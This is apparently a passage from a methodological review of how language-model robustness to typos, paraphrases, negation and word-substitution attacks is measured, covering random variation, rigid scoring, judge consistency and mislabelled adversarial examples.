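If machine-written text is easier for all language models, as Romanou and colleagues suspect, such comparisons would not reveal it. Tests that use GPT-4o's paraphrases would then underestimate how much human rewording lowers every model's performance. They cite a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues in which instructions reworded by people consistently lowered performance. Romanou's annotators gave about 98 percent of GPT-4o's paraphrases one of the two highest marks for quality, but an excellent paraphrase can still be more standard than what a person would type.

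The test is also limited to constructions that the rewriting model can produce correctly. When annotators reject half of the rewrites of one kind, the remaining half may be the simpler ones.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

Studies use the word "typo" for very different amounts of damage. The typo test in Brittlebench gives every word a 50 percent chance of an error, while FLUKE makes a minimal change such as "fantstic" for "fantastic". LANTERN, which tests small open models, alters 10, 30 or 50 percent of the words in a question. It reports the levels separately, which is more useful than a single figure because it shows how quickly performance falls as more words are altered.

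The reported loss depends just as much on how a study combines its edits. In Brittlebench, for example, Claude's loss of 6.5 points to word-level edits is for the most harmful of six edits, while the average over all six is 3.2 points. Adding more edits to a group can raise the first figure but cannot lower it. Neither figure is comparable with U, which counts changed answers rather than lost accuracy. In the example of the ten reviews, three answers changed but the number of correct answers fell by one.

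How many edits count as keeping the meaning depends on what the judge is asked to check. Romanou and colleagues had a language model judge whether their riskiest word-level edits had removed information needed for the answer, and it found only five failures among 2,400 items. In Tran's *perturber* study, the judge compared the meaning of the whole text and rejected about a quarter of the word-level edits. Both judges could be right, since a question can lose some of its meaning and still have the same answer.

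Most of these benchmarks test only edits that are supposed to keep the correct answer. Kostić and colleagues and Romanou and colleagues both exclude other edits by design. *LANTERN* includes a few edits that change the answer. In one variant, "None of these" replaces the correct option and becomes the right choice. In another, an instruction to give exactly two responses is changed to require four, and the program that checks the output is updated to match. These edits test whether a model notices a new requirement, but they don't involve negation or a reversed opinion.

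FLUKE comes closest to testing both abilities, since negation changed the label of 53 percent of its film reviews and 49 percent of its pronoun sentences. However, its U for negation combines the items whose label changed with those whose label stayed the same. A U of 20 percent could come from a model that ignores a "not" that reverses the verdict, or from one that changes its verdict whenever "not" appears. Separate scores for the two groups would distinguish these faults. The wrong answers would also help identify the cause of an error. In the problem about the varsity teams, a model that still answers 17 has probably missed the added "not" or memorized the original problem, while one that answers 8 has more likely made an arithmetic error.

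## Checks on the tests: random variation, scoring and wrong labels

A robustness test can indicate a weakness that the model doesn't have. The model's answers may vary by chance, the scoring program may misread them, or an edited text may have the wrong label. Researchers have checked tests for all these faults, and some large effects shrink or disappear after correction.

### How often answers change when the text doesn't

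Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *q* on each run, the chance that exactly one of two runs is correct is

2*q*(1 − *q*)

or 9.5 percent at *q* = 0.95. A test that runs each question once before an edit and once after it would then report that the edit changed 9.5 percent of the results, even if the edit did nothing.

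Accuracy alone doesn't show how large this effect is. A model that gets the same 95 of 100 questions right on every run is also 95 percent accurate, but its results never change. Measuring the effect requires running the unmodified text more than once.

Searches for harmful edits make the problem worse, because a search succeeds if the model fails just once. If the search tries 20 harmless versions of a question and the model gets each one right with probability 0.95, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) controls for this in tests of two small open models on mathematics problems. The researchers ran each original question as many times as their attack program, MASTER, queried the model. Repetition alone increased the number of failures, but MASTER increased it further in every setting.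 The researchers also reran each version that had caused a failure five times, and the models kept failing at a high rate, so those failures are unlikely to be due to chance.

A small test adds sampling error. If an edit changes the result on 10 of 100 items, the standard error is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 3 percentage points

and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent. Each test in FLUKE has about 100 items, so a difference of a few points between two kinds of edit there means little.

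A study can deal with most of this by making the model always choose its most probable next word, repeating the unmodified prompts and reporting confidence intervals. Few studies do all three. Romanou and colleagues, for example, had no repeated runs, so they call their estimate of the variation due to rewording an upper bound.

### Comparing an edit with a harmless one

Even a repeatable change in the answer may have little to do with the feature the researchers meant to test. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9 percent of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question and kept the gender the same, the model changed its answer on 14.1 percent, so the first result may reflect little gender bias.

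The 0.8-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 3 points, so the data don't show any special sensitivity to gender, although they can't exclude a small one. A model that changes its diagnosis after a harmless paraphrase is still unreliable, unless the changes are random. The paraphrase comparison can't show whether they are, so Yang and colleagues also sampled answers to unchanged prompts in part of their work.

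Replacing one word with another always changes more than the intended feature, since the new word may be rarer or fit the sentence less well. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. They applied this comparison to an earlier study of treatment decisions that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and to writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. If each test had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, about six would be significant even with no real effect. The method can still detect real effects, as it found clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

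They also recommend measuring changes in the model's probabilities instead of counting changed answers. A count of changed answers leaves out a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85 but includes a smaller fall from 0.51 to 0.49, because only the smaller fall reverses the answer.

The same comparison would help with negated questions. When a model stops answering "Madrid" after someone inserts "not", this counts as a success in the answer change rate, but some such changes might have happened with any rewording. Subtracting the change rate for harmless paraphrases would give a better estimate of the negation's effect.

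### When the scoring program misreads the answer

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the sensitivity to prompts reported for language models comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and small open models, on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they used GPT-4o to write 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and the answer format but not the question. The models always produced their most probable next word, so random variation should have had little effect.

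The conventional method for scoring multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities the model gives to the option labels and counts the most probable label as its choice, without having the model write an answer. This can go wrong if the model would have started its reply with something other than a label. Hua and colleagues compared this scoring method with letting the model reply freely and having Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether the reply matched the correct answer.

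The effect was large for Gemma 2, an open model from Google, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. With conventional scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, which must be a mistake, because a range that wide over 12 templates implies a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. The correct range is probably 1.7 points.

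The table shows how well the models' rankings agreed between templates, where 1 means the same order every time. For the multiple-choice benchmarks (the first three rows), both columns cover the same four open models. For the last column, people checked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark and counted the questions on which all 12 templates gave the same result, right or wrong.

| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, conventional scoring | Ranking agreement, judge | Questions with the same result on all templates |
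|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | not tested | 0.81 | 88% |

Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their data support this for average scores and, on most of the benchmarks, for rankings, but not for individual answers. Across all six benchmarks, changing the template changed whether the answer was right on 27 percent of the questions. People judged these answers, so rigid scoring can't explain the changes. On MATH, this happened on nearly a third of the questions, even though the rankings hardly moved.

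The comparison also changes two things, since the judge scores a free reply and the conventional method uses probabilities. The benefit may come mostly from letting the model answer in its own words. On MATH, a carefully written program that recognises equivalent formulas was as stable as the judge, which suggests that a language model isn't essential for scoring.

Some of the largest losses reported elsewhere should be checked in the same way. In Brittlebench, extra quotation marks lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B to 21.9 percent, about the same as guessing on questions with four or five options. The quotation marks may have caused the model to give more wrong answers, or to reply in a form that the scoring program couldn't parse. Reading a sample of the replies would show which happened.

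### Are the judges any steadier?

A language model that scores answers may itself be sensitive to wording. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, reply to Hua and colleagues by testing 25 judges from six providers on 880 items. Each judge saw every item twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded one, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They then computed

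effect of rewording = agreement between wordings − agreement between repeats

If a judge agrees with itself on 97 percent of repeats and 92 percent of reworded pairs, rewording lowers its agreement by 5 percentage points. Subtracting one rate from the other removes the judge's random variation, but it can make a very erratic judge look stable. A judge that tossed a coin would agree with itself half the time in both cases, so rewording would appear to have no effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about a judge on a task where its agreement between repeats is below 90 percent.

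Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the loss exceeded the threshold set for practical importance. The largest loss, about three times the next largest, came when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. In the other three tasks, judges chose between two answers.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that rewording the prompt reversed the judge's majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. The cases come from ten questions and two OpenAI models, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 50 percent. Some of the reversals may also be due to chance, because each majority came from 20 runs, and a judge that picks two answers about equally often can easily produce different majorities under different prompts.

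Neither study much weakens the main result of Hua and colleagues. Their judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether a reply matched it, which is much easier than rating coherence. When they replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, the scores hardly changed, and human annotators largely agreed with the judge. The problem is more serious for tests in which the judge has no reference answer, such as when it decides whether a paraphrase has kept its meaning.

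Bellibatlu and colleagues also found serious faults in their own earlier benchmark, which they withdrew. In one template, "yes" and "no" had the opposite meanings from those in the other templates, so a judge that followed the instructions correctly gave opposite answers and appeared inconsistent. The correct option also came first in every comparison, so a judge that always answered "A" would have looked perfect.

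### When a "successful" attack changes the meaning

Attack programs that substitute words count an attack as successful when the classifier's answer changes. But the new answer may be right if the substitution also changed the correct label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from one such program, TextFooler. A positive review said that the filmmakers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT labelled the result negative, as many readers would.

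Morris and colleagues asked people whether texts altered by TextFooler and by an older program from Alzantot and colleagues kept their meaning. Answers ranged from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages were 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the older program, both below the 4 that Morris and colleagues require. An automatic grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50 percent of TextFooler's texts and 32 percent of the older program's, or 38 percent overall. For example, "a grating, emaciated flick" became "a grates, lanky flick".

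They then made TextFooler stricter. It could swap only words with very similar vectors, the whole sentence had to stay very similar by an automatic measure, and the grammar checker had to find no new errors. The table shows the results against BERT.

| Data | Meaning rating, original / strict | Attack success in percent, original / strict |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 / 4.06 | 85.0 / 13.9 |
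| Yelp reviews | 3.05 / 3.94 | 93.2 / 5.3 |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 / 4.18 | 86.6 / 10.6 |
| SNLI inference | not rated | 94.5 / 7.2 |
| MNLI inference | not rated | 95.1 / 14.8 |

The strict rules also exclude many good substitutions, as Hauser and colleagues point out, so the attack has fewer chances to find a real fault. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that 70 or 80 percent of the original successes were invalid. Some faults also remain under the strict rules. For example, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" made BERT classify the review as positive.

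Most of the drop came from the requirement that swapped words be similar. Removing it raised the success rate to between 53 and 87 percent, while removing the grammar check raised it by less than 2 points. Grammar mistakes are also a poor sign of a wrong label. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) found that people introduced new grammatical errors in 34.7 percent of the texts they altered by hand to fool a classifier, compared with 22.4 percent for the automatic attack that did so least often.

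Morris and colleagues report average ratings, not the share of attacks that changed the meaning. The estimate by Hauser and colleagues that 96 to 99 percent did so rests on a calculation from individual swaps. For TextFooler, people gave only 24 percent of the swaps a score above "somewhat agree" when asked whether they preserved the meaning in context. If swaps are independent, the share of texts in which every swap is acceptable falls quickly:

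one swap: 24 percent; two swaps: 0.24² ≈ 6 percent; three swaps: 0.24³ ≈ 1 percent

Averaging over the number of swaps in each text gives an estimate that about 4 percent of TextFooler's texts are acceptable. Hauser and colleagues think this is, if anything, too high, because readers probably become less tolerant as changes accumulate. But it could also be too low if good swaps occur together, because some sentences have many suitable synonyms and others have none. In that case, up to 24 percent of the texts could be acceptable.

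Their attack results are more direct evidence. When they applied TextFooler's minimum similarity between swapped words to another program, BERT-Attack, its success rate on AG News fell from 79 to 21 percent. The rate for PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet, fell from 65 to 16 percent. Most of the two programs' successes had therefore depended on swaps below that minimum.

An alteration can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) reports that people classified altered texts about as accurately as the originals, even though the alterations included replacing "isis shooting" with "isis filming". A reader can see that such a text is garbled and still know its category, so the classifier's new answer is a real error.

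Wrong labels are also concentrated among an attack's reported successes, as they were among the sentences that all four of Barnes and colleagues' classifiers "failed". People therefore need to check the successes and not just a random sample of the edits.

### Does robustness follow from mastering the task?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that researchers could pay less attention to robustness, because it emerges once a model masters a task. Their main evidence is the close relation between accuracy and consistency described earlier. They also found a correlation of 0.91 between accuracy and robustness in ToRR, a separate benchmark on reading tables.

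The 24 conditions include only two wordings of the prompt template, combined with two numbers of solved examples, three levels of added noise (such as tabs in place of spaces) and two settings for randomness. Both settings leave some random variation in the model's answers. This could produce part of the relation without any sensitivity to wording, because a model that is uncertain about a hard question will be wrong more often and will also vary more from run to run.

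A model can also be robust without being accurate. On FinQA, one of the ToRR datasets, Llama 3.1 8B has an accuracy of 4 percent and the highest robustness score of the 14 models, 63 percent. ToRR measures how much a model's score varies, so a model that is nearly always wrong appears stable. Romanou and colleagues conclude from their own data that one cannot infer a model's robustness from its average performance.

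The evidence also doesn't cover negation, since none of the 24 conditions changes the correct answer. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues state that their conclusions may not extend to edits that change the meaning or to strong attacks.

A result would contradict their claim only if the model had nearly perfect accuracy on a task's original texts but gave inconsistent answers to harmless rewordings. People would also have to confirm that the correct answer was still the same, and repeated runs would have to rule out chance. Failures on label-changing edits would be enough to contradict the broader idea that high accuracy makes a model ready for use, provided that people could still answer the edited questions.

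FLUKE's results on school mathematics problems come close to the second kind of result. For GPT-5, U was 7 percent with negation but averaged 1.2 percent over the other 12 kinds of edit. For DeepSeek R1, the figures were 9 and 1.4 percent. Because U was so low for the other edits, random variation on this task must have been small and can't explain the effect of negation. But 7 percent is only seven problems, U also counts answers that improved, and no one measured how well people solve the negated versions.

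BERT's results on contrast sets are clearer, though the model is old. It was almost as accurate as people on the original film reviews, but it often kept its answer after an edit reversed the correct label. The nine models tested by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues are slightly more accurate than BERT on IMDB. Running them on the same edited reviews would show whether they change their answers when the correct label changes.
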